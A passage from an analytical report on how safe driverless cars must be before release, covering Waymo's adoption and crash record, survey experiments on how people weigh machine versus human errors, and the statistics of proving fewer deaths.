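In the small version, however, nearly all of the gain from early release comes from the head start in adoption, and little comes from practice. A pilot of a few hundred cars would provide the practice but not the head start, so the number of lives lost under the proposal depends on how large a pilot may grow.

Changing Lanes also argues that the standard is achievable because Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, already meets it, with 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But the proposed rule also covers all injury crashes, and Waymo has 82 percent fewer of those, which makes it between five and six times safer by that measure. The rule as written would therefore keep Waymo in the pilot stage.

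### What has happened since 2017

Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix that October, and *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars drove about 70,000 miles without a human driver that year. They drove 40 million in 2024. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Waymo was adding 50 million miles every quarter, or about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. In the small version, driverless cars would by now account for one mile in eight. Real adoption would start more slowly than a straight line, but that would hardly explain a two-thousandfold difference.

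Strict safety thresholds explain little of this gap. Arizona has allowed driverless cars with few conditions since 2018, yet Waymo's cars in Phoenix covered only 454,000 miles in 2022. A lack of willing passengers also explains little of it. Tens of thousands of people had already signed up when Waymo began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company had only about 4,000 vehicles in October. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that it wants 20,000 by the end of 2027.

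Autonomous cars became much safer than human drivers while there were still few of them. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and did not complete its first million driverless miles until January 2023. By then its engineers had spent years testing with a person behind the wheel and run billions of miles in simulation. Over the first 56.7 million driverless miles, to January 2025, its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to a study cited in Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026).

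This looks a lot like the condition Kalra and Groves found implausible, in which safety improves greatly without widespread deployment. It is also close to the last row of the table, where waiting loses no lives. The match is imperfect because Waymo has reached this level mostly in warm cities and at moderate speeds, while a national fleet would also need to drive on icy rural roads.

There is less evidence that deployment itself speeds improvement. Waymo reported 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in September 2025, after about 100 million miles, and 82 percent fewer by July 2026, after more than 220 million. Its injury crash rate thus fell from 20 to 18 percent of the human rate, a drop of only about a tenth, while its total mileage more than doubled. These figures may understate how much it learned, since the company kept entering unfamiliar cities and its advantage did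 not shrink.

The RAND model also treats driverless cars as one group, but Changing Lanes describes a wide gap between the safest and least safe operators. Waymo's miles do not train its competitors' software. Baidu, which runs a large robotaxi service in China, has said its cars are ten times safer than human drivers, but Young and colleagues found much less published data for it. A 10 percent threshold would now mainly let in weaker companies. Their cars would save lives where they replaced human drivers, but deaths would rise where they replaced Waymo's cars.

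Robotaxis also drive to pick people up. Hubbard (2026) found that nearly half of Waymo's California miles now carry no passenger (*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If exactly half were empty, a robotaxi 10 percent safer per mile would cause 80 percent more deaths than private cars making the same trips. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes per mile would become a 64 percent reduction per trip. Kalra and Groves let users enter a change in total travel, so their model can account for empty miles. But "10 percent safer" is a poor threshold unless a regulator counts those miles too.

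### Newer estimates

Two estimates published in December 2025 use Waymo's crash record to calculate how many lives its cars would save at different levels of adoption. Neither compares release thresholds. Young and colleagues assume that driverless cars are 85 percent safer and calculate that they would prevent about 350 deaths a year if they accounted for 1 percent of US travel, 3,500 at 10 percent and 17,400 at 50 percent.

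| Robotaxi trips double every | 1% of US trips | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 12 months | 2034 | 2037 | 2039 |
| 18 months | 2038 | 2043 | 2046 |

Waymo's mileage has grown about fivefold since 2024, slightly faster than the rate in the middle row. No one knows whether it can keep growing that fast for another decade.

The other estimate, by surgeons in Toronto, covers injuries over ten years. Byford reports in *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries* that the estimate ranges from 67,000 injuries avoided if the cars account for 1 percent of miles and halve the risk to more than 1 million if they reach 10 percent of miles by 2035 and cut the risk by 80 percent. Even the highest figure is within the margin of error of the forecast for a future without driverless cars. The lead author told Howe, in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*,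 that he was surprised by how much the results depended on adoption.

Campaigners often cite the deaths during a delay without accounting for how much of the driving autonomous cars would do. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard* counts 135 road deaths in Washington since the city's delay in allowing robotaxis began. It estimates that the cars would prevent 44 deaths a year if they did all the driving and 4 a year if they did a tenth of it.

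The same distinction determines how many deaths a pause would cause now. At the national death rate, human drivers would kill two or three people over the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars currently drive in a year. If the cars are 85 percent safer, taking them off the road for a year would directly cause about two more deaths. But if the pause also delayed all later growth by a year, and driverless cars eventually did half of the country's driving, it would cause about 17,000. Which figure is closer depends on whether companies keep building and testing cars during the pause.

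## Experiments on how people judge machine errors

RAND's comparison assumes that people will use driverless cars soon after regulators allow them. But in surveys, most people say they want a driverless car to be several times safer than the average driver. Only part of that demand comes from the driver being a machine, since people also want a human taxi driver to be much better than average. The extra safety they want from machines corresponds to an error weight between just over 1 and about 5, and much of that range comes from how researchers asked the question.

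### How safe people say the cars must be

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, which road risks they would accept. According to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a press summary of their study, half of the respondents judged human-driven cars and half judged self-driving ones. Each question gave a risk, such as one death per so many kilometers, with four answers ranging from "never accept" to "fully accept". Comparing the two groups implied that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Respondents were not deliberately setting a higher standard for machines, since each judged only one type of car.

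Half of the respondents would accept self-driving cars only at a death rate 350 times lower than the present global rate for traffic, which is 17.4 per 100,000 people a year. Most of that difference reflects a dislike of road deaths in general. Machines had to be only four to five times as safe as people, so respondents who judged human drivers must have wanted a rate some 70 to 90 times lower than the present one. Liu and colleagues used both numbers to propose three bands like those of the British safety regulator. A car less safe than human drivers would be unacceptable, one four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and one about a hundred times as safe would be broadly acceptable.

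*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) covers three studies with 4,566 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In the first study, 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel imagined ordering a ride from Uber or Lyft, about half with a self-driving car and the rest with a human driver whose safety record the company had measured. They marked on a slider the smallest reduction in accidents, compared with the average driver, that would persuade them to ride. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer, the level at which such cars would be released under RAND's most lenient policy.

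The second study gave 896 people the same choice but asked what share of American drivers the car or driver would have to outperform. The wording was confusing because the introduction explained "10% safer" as a lower lifetime chance of dying in a crash, while the answer scale used percentile ranks. A car that is safer than 90 percent of drivers does not necessarily eliminate 90 percent of crashes. Shariff and his coauthors suspect that many people in the first study had also answered as if the scale were a ranking.

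People were less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human, except at the lowest levels of safety, where the preference reversed. In the second study, 19 people would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the worst drivers in the country, but only one would ride with a human that bad. Shariff and colleagues guess that the 19 were enthusiasts who wanted the experience.

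### People who think they drive better than average

Most people believe they drive more safely than most others, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. In the first study, the median respondent thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the second, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers. Bonnefon adds in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 5 percent of respondents gave themselves a score reserved for the best driver in the United States.

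Some of this confidence may be justified. A small number of drunk or reckless drivers cause a large share of deaths, so most people could be right that they have fewer crashes than average. The rough estimate for British-style "careful and competent" drivers is that removing drunk and distracted driving would cut American deaths by 38 percent. But that is well short of 66 percent, and only half of drivers can be in the top half on a percentile scale.

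A person who really does drive much better than average would be less safe in a car that only slightly beats the average. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) found that most of the American drivers in his online sample wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe in one or buy one. This preference matters beyond the choice of whether to ride, because most also wanted the same level of safety before they would allow the cars on public roads, where the cars would be replacing other people's driving.

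The regressions from the first two studies differ on how much of the demand comes from self-rating and how much from dislike of machines. In the first study, at the 75 percent level, people who rated their own driving above that level had about 77 percent lower odds of accepting the ride, while replacing the human driver with a machine lowered the odds by only about 30 percent. In the second study, self-rating mattered a great deal when the driver was human but less when it was a machine. People who ranked themselves below the 75th percentile were fairly willing to accept a human driver at that level, with odds three times those for a machine. Among people who ranked themselves higher, the difference nearly vanished.

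The third study tested whether correcting people's view of themselves would lower the standards they set. This was the only correction the researchers tried. They told half of 1,925 online workers about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one of three examples. Self-ratings fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and the standard people set for a human driver also fell. The standard for a self-driving car barely changed, and the small change could easily have been due to chance.

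That failure casts doubt on the idea that people demand very safe cars because they overrate their own driving. The two answers may instead be correlated because someone who drags one slider far to the right may do the same with the next. The correction was also brief and abstract, and participants neither saw their own driving records nor went for a ride in a car.

In the third study, people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a machine to be safer than 79 percent. The human standard was therefore 18 percentage points above the median driver, and the machine standard was 29 points above. The 11-point difference is specific to machines, and it would probably have been smaller without the correction, which lowered only the human standard.

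### What happens after people see a machine fail

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to use a machine that performs at least as well as a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which introduced the term, argued more narrowly that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes.

In their largest experiment, 1,036 online participants predicted American states' ranks by number of airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of large airports. A statistical model made the same predictions with about half the error. Some participants first saw ten rounds of the model's forecasts, their own or both, while others saw none. They all then chose whether the model's next forecast or their own would determine a bonus of up to $1. *Reproducing the original findings*, a later analysis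 of the same data, gives the number who made each choice.

| What participants had seen | Participants | Share betting on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Most people preferred the model before they saw it make mistakes. Seeing it perform reduced the share who chose it by 10 to 19 percentage points, even though nearly everyone who saw both the model's forecasts and their own had seen the model do better. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make people less willing to use their own forecasts. The model would have earned them an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for their own forecasts.

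In three further experiments, participants predicted how well business students had done, and those who had seen the model err were similarly reluctant to bet on it. In one of these experiments, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's instead of their own. They bet on the model more often than people in the matching experiment who chose between the model's forecasts and their own, so attachment to one's own judgment probably explains some of the aversion.

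Part of the lost confidence was reasonable. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed six. Those who had seen the model perform expected 15 or 16, which was closer to the truth. But lower expectations do not explain all of the lost confidence. Among people who still thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 55 percent bet on it if they had seen it perform, compared with 63 percent if they had not.

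Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes. This may help explain why people abandon a machine after one bad forecast, which makes more sense if they believe it will repeat every error forever. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 905 people in several experiments, one of them about tattoo designs. The preference for humans over AI shrank significantly when both showed improvement over time.

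*Reproducing the original findings* confirms the 2015 calculations but does not test new people. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* is more informative. It replicated a 2018 follow-up experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues and again found that aversion fell significantly when people could adjust the algorithm's result, even by a few percent. Forecasters can easily have that kind of control, but robotaxi passengers cannot be allowed to adjust the steering, even slightly.

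### Where people prefer the machine

Other experiments find no initial aversion to algorithms. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), 56 percent of participants initially took investment advice from a human and 57.7 percent took it from an algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the seventh day, the gap was 16 percentage points in favor of the algorithm. The participants were online workers, who may be more comfortable with technology than most people.

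To explain why results differ so much, Jackson Lu of MIT and seven coauthors combined 442 results from 163 studies, with about 82,000 participants, in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and did not think the task needed personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred the human. The preference was 0.27 standard deviations in the first case and 0.50 in the second. With a gap of 0.50, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64 percent of the time, so many people disagree with the average.

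MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people favor AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews. Driving seems closer to fraud detection, because few passengers want a driver who understands them as individuals. On this theory, people should come to prefer driverless cars once they believe the cars drive better. However, most of the combined studies measured which adviser or decision maker people liked, not how many deaths they would tolerate.

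Familiarity also affects how people judge errors. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college that tested its admissions process on 100 past applications. The person or algorithm being tested missed 16 of the 30 students who had gone on to fail. Some participants read that human officers had done this work for ten years, that most colleges used them and that the system depended on them. Others read the same about algorithms. Participants then rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about it on six-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

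| Usual way of reviewing applications | Rating when the algorithm erred | Rating when the human erred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

Describing the algorithm as the normal choice cut the difference by 60 percent, mostly because people became harsher toward the human. When participants in the paper's two studies recommended a decision maker for the future, some results even showed a bias against humans who erred where algorithms were the norm. So people's apparent dislike of machines may partly be a dislike of whatever is new. If that applies to cars, people in cities with many robotaxis should become more forgiving of them. Evidence from an imaginary college is not enough to establish this, especially since none of the college's mistakes were fatal.

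Attempts to reduce algorithm aversion usually have some effect. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.23, which is small by the usual standards. Shariff and his coauthors suggest that companies talk less about safety. People react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm, so a company that promises to eliminate 90 percent of deaths may face more anger after a crash than one that promises a convenient ride.

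### When one machine's mistake counts against the others

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in different settings. In all four, people generalized more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. A mistake by one AI system lowered their opinion of other AI systems, apparently again because they believed that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

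Generalizing from one car's error to the rest of its fleet makes sense because all the cars run the same software, whereas one person driving into a flood is little evidence of how other people drive. But one crash is much better evidence that a flaw exists than of how often it kills. If a fleet is expected to have ten serious crashes a year and has eleven, it is hardly more dangerous than it seemed before, even though the eleventh crash may look alarming.

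Applying the lesson to another company's cars is harder to justify, because they may have different sensors and a much better record. The belief that machines never learn is also mostly wrong for fleets. A company can correct thousands of cars after one crash if its update is sound, while millions of human drivers never hear about a given crash and so can't learn from it.

If people judge other companies by one company's errors, that could start the backlash Kalra feared. A regulator who lets in a weak operator would therefore risk that backlash as well as the deaths the operator causes.

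### Blame when a person shares control

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues described crashes in which two drivers shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient toward faulty automation.

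A real crash followed a similar pattern. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

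Blaming a person for one death evidently did not stop the public from becoming more afraid of self-driving cars. Shariff and his coauthors cite American Automobile Association surveys in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. A fatal Tesla crash in March 2018 may also have contributed to the increase.

The weight the public gives to a system's errors may depend on whether a human supervisor is in the car. People can put some of the blame on the supervisor, so the system's faults may attract too little attention. Removing the supervisor could make the public much less tolerant even if the crash rate stayed the same.

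### Worry about human drivers

If people demand so much from machines because they take human driving for granted, worrying about human drivers might make them more tolerant. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, looked for this effect in about 5,160 Americans' answers to a 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Nearly half of the Americans surveyed thought people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier.

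Worry about speeding, drunk driving and similar dangers was very weakly connected to how people rated AI as a driver compared with humans. Among people with the same general attitude to AI, each extra unit of worry went with a rating 0.037 points more favorable to AI on a four-category scale. But worried people also had a less favorable view of AI in general, which lowered the rating by 0.025 points. The total effect was 0.012 points, too small to distinguish from zero. General attitude to AI predicted the rating far better than worry did.

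Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, sorted 5,255 people from the same survey into four groups by their views of AI. The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists", contained 43 percent, and "Extreme Alarm" contained another 29 percent. Groups more concerned about AI also saw local driving hazards as more serious. Whether people thought AI drove better than humans depended on trust, not on how concerned they were. A campaign that emphasizes the dangers of human drivers may therefore do little to improve people's views of driverless cars, and could even leave people more anxious about both.

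### What people say and what they do

The car surveys asked about vehicles that hardly anyone had ridden in. Shariff and his coauthors ran their third study on May 22, 2018, two months after the Tempe crash and before any company had opened a driverless taxi service to the general public. They acknowledge that people's behavior could differ substantially from their survey answers, and mention stories of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after the ride began.

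Millions of people have since taken robotaxis, enough to support a growing business, but this does not show that the surveys were wrong. Waymo's riders are self-selected, and its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, which would satisfy many people who had asked for a car four or five times as safe. Nobody knows how many would ride in a robotaxi that was only 10 percent safer, because no company advertises one. Most passengers also have little idea of the crash rate, so their decision to ride reflects how safe they feel and how much they value the trip. Ridership doesn't measure what pedestrians accept, since they can't choose whether robotaxis drive near them.

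People also apply different standards in different settings. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, asked 170 people how important it was that their AI tools be accurate. Twenty-four percent answered "extremely important" for work and 9 percent for personal life. The questions did not define accuracy or ask about human mistakes, so the answers don't directly measure an error weight. But the difference is a reason not to apply a number from a taxi survey to medicine or office software.

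### Turning the answers into error weights

Under the rule for known rates, demanding that cars be four times as safe as human drivers amounts to an error weight of 4. The main experiments then imply the following.

| Experiment | Comparison | Implied error weight |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Self-driving cars with human-driven cars | 4 to 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Self-driving cars with present road deaths | 350 |
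| Shariff and colleagues, third study | Self-driving car with the average driver | About 4.2 |
| Shariff and colleagues, third study | Self-driving car with an acceptable human driver | About 1.6 |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline forecasts | The model's errors with one's own | Above 1.3 |

Converting the third car study's answers to weights requires an assumption about how much crash risk varies among drivers, because the answers were percentile ranks. The table uses an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation of drivers' crash risk equals the average risk. A driver safer than 79 percent of others then has 24 percent of the average risk, which gives a weight of 4.2, and one safer than 68 percent has 39 percent of the average risk, which gives a weight of 2.6. The part specific to machines is the first weight divided by the second, or 1.6. If the standard deviation were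 only half the average, the weights would be about 1.7 and 1.4, and the part specific to machines would drop to 1.2.

For the airline forecasts, the calculation uses the errors people expected. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to miss by 6.5 places on average and themselves to miss by 8.3, yet 58 percent bet on themselves. To make that bet, someone with those beliefs would have to treat an error by the model as at least 1.3 times as bad as an equal error of their own. The figure would be 1.9 if it were calculated from the actual errors.

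If driverless cars took over all American driving, a weight of 1.6 would permit up to about 24,000 deaths a year, and a weight of 5 fewer than 8,000. The estimates of 1.6 and 4 to 5 come closest to what a regulator needs, because both compare a machine with a person doing the same job. They differ by a factor of about three, and the studies used different countries, samples and scales, so nobody can tell which of these differences explains the gap.

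The car figures may also all overstate how much worse people think a machine-caused death is. A respondent who reads that a car is 75 percent safer may not believe it. Someone who suspects that the true crash rate could be four times the stated one might demand a fourfold margin while valuing every death equally, and better evidence would reduce that demand. How people rate their own driving has a similar effect. Someone who believes they cause 66 percent fewer accidents than average, and wants only to be as safe as when they drive themselves, will ask for a car about three times as safe as the average driver.

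The sliders also let respondents ask for a 90 percent reduction without giving anything up, and nobody told them that a higher standard might cost lives by keeping the cars off the road. The heart failure survey used to set a threshold for medical devices handled this better because patients had to accept one risk to reduce another. A comparable question about cars would describe a city where human drivers kill 100 people a year and ask how few deaths machines would have to cause there before the respondent would let them take over. Answers would still depend on whether people believed the numbers, but the question would make them weigh the deaths from withholding the cars against the deaths from releasing them.

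## What Waymo's crash record can prove

Regulators need to know how many deaths driverless cars cause, as well as how many the public would accept, which surveys can estimate. Waymo is the only American operator with a public record long enough to try to estimate the deaths caused. On city streets, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, probably by a factor of four or more. The record is still too short to prove that they are involved in fewer fatal crashes.

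Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The counts below follow from its published figures. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but treat the estimate for human drivers as exact.

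| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Times as safe | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 5.6 | 4.8 to 6.5 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 5.5 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 13 | 6 to 33 |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 7 | 4 to 16 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 19 | 7 to 94 |

Koopman worries that a fleet could lower the average risk by moving it onto people outside the cars. The pedestrian and cyclist rows show no sign of that.

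### The human benchmark

Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA has required of driverless car companies since 2021. Those reports include crashes that cause only scratches, which human drivers rarely mention to the police, so the comparison uses only outcomes that police records also capture. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them or whether the injured person was inside the Waymo.

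The human benchmark is built from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts count only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo's cars drive most. The benchmark depends heavily on location. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The analysts do not adjust for time of day. Waymo says the share of its driving done overnight is about four times the average person's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this omission probably makes Waymo look worse than it should.

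Crash rates for Waymo and human drivers should be compared by counting crashed vehicles. When two human-driven cars collide, both count, just as a Waymo counts whether it hits or is hit. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate makes its relative risk look about 70 percent higher than it is.

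The most debatable step is a correction for crashes that are not reported to the police. A federal estimate puts these at 32 percent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696, or from 5.6 times Waymo's number to 3.8 times. The airbag and serious-injury figures include no such correction.

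The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV going around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police data also omit human-driven cars that contribute to a crash without being touched, but a self-driving car that tends to stop in bad places could cause more of these crashes than people do.

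### Outside checks on the injury figures

The strongest independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that only 22 percent would or might have been reported. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, 68 percent fewer than human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). They had 81 percent fewer nonfatal injury crashes (interval 68 to 89 percent).

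The two studies reach their similar reductions, 81 percent and Waymo's 82, from very different rates, so the first figure doesn't directly confirm the second. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate at 1.49 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark, because they used averages for whole urban areas and added nothing for unreported crashes. They also counted fewer injury crashes by Waymo, 0.28 per million miles against 0.67. A critic could combine the higher Waymo rate with the lower human one and get a reduction of 55 percent. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts very minor injuries only in Waymo's crashes, but even then Waymo's injury rate is lower than the human one.

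Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people were there to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, across all operators, someone was injured in 28 percent of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of those with human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42 percent of that gap. Counting airbag crashes avoids this problem because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and those crashes are down by the same 82 percent.

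Waymo's own researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 percent rarer than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent).

Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because a claim against Waymo means someone holds it responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so Waymo also outperforms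 this stricter baseline. The 92 percent figure is based on two injury claims where about 26 would have been expected, so chance alone gives it an uncertainty range of roughly 72 to 99 percent.

### The arithmetic for deaths

In 2024 Americans died on the roads at a rate of about 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring 3.2 deaths. Suppose that Waymo's cars had been involved in none. If their true rate is λ deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing no deaths over that distance is

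e^(−2.71λ),

which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 1.1. A perfect record would therefore only just show, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars were safer than the average American driver.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this calculation famous in 2016 with *Driving to Safety*. Using the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Measuring its death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about 12 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release and would need other kinds of evidence. Waymo reached roughly 275 million miles in the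 summer of 2026 by carrying paying passengers for years.

Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash involving a Waymo, in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when, by Waymo's account, an SUV hit them at high speed, causing a six-car pileup that killed one person. The second fatal crash was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot, and another car then struck him. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page on a law firm's website, adds a third in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. According to a preliminary police account, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo.

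Two deaths in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.09 to 2.7. Drivers who matched the national rate would have had two or fewer deaths over that distance about 37 percent of the time.

However, this comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should. The national rate counts a death in a two-car crash once, although two cars were involved, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash in which one of its cars was hit. Teoh and colleagues provide a human figure counted the same way as Waymo's. In the cities they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo was in two. That is a reduction of two-thirds, but the 95 percent range runs from 96 percent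 fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21 percent more. The benchmark is also rough, since it leaves out Atlanta and does not account for Waymo's driving in the busiest parts of each city.

### Counting only the crashes Waymo caused

None of the accounts of the three deaths puts the main blame on the Waymo, although no court has ruled on any of them. If we count only deaths that a Waymo caused, the total so far is zero, and the calculation for a perfect record roughly applies. The human count must also include only deaths that the drivers caused, because other people cause many of the fatal crashes that careful drivers are involved in. The national rate counts each death once, so it is a rough upper limit on the rate of deaths that human drivers cause. On that basis, human drivers would have caused at most 3.2 deaths, and the chance of their causing none would be at least 4 percent.

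Less serious crashes fit the same pattern. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and plausibly shared the blame. In that crash, in Santa Monica, the Waymo braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before striking a child near a school. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, which is some evidence that Waymos don't invite these crashes by braking abruptly, though the difference could just about be chance.

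Descriptions of fault are somewhat suspect because the companies write them. Jang used an AI model to identify the striking vehicle from the companies' narratives. In 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model correctly identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven.

The record does not show that deaths fall as much as serious injuries do. Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death presumably include both fatal ones, whereas only about one in ten such crashes is fatal for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but a pattern would have an obvious explanation, since a car that avoids causing crashes can still be hit by a speeding SUV at a red light. In Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the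 driver who started the crash and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but they come from the company's own simulations.

### Zipper's and Reimer's doubts

David Zipper, a transport writer and senior fellow at MIT, made the best-known case against Waymo's claims in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), when Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles. He quotes the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, who calculated that two fatal crashes over that distance gave Waymo a higher death rate than ordinary drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. Raifman's comparison has the mismatch described above. If we count the vehicles involved in fatal crashes, the human figure for the same distance would be 2.8, so the record at that time did not show whether Waymo or human drivers were safer.

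Raifman and Koopman were right that the distance was too short, and Waymo's head of safety research, Trent Victor, agreed that it was too short to compare deaths. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. The distance needed depends on how safe the cars are and on what Waymo has to prove. If there is no fourth fatal crash, Waymo could show after about 400 million miles that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At its present pace, it would reach that distance in early 2027. Showing that the cars are four times as safe as human drivers would take about 2 billion miles, even if they are actually ten times as safe.

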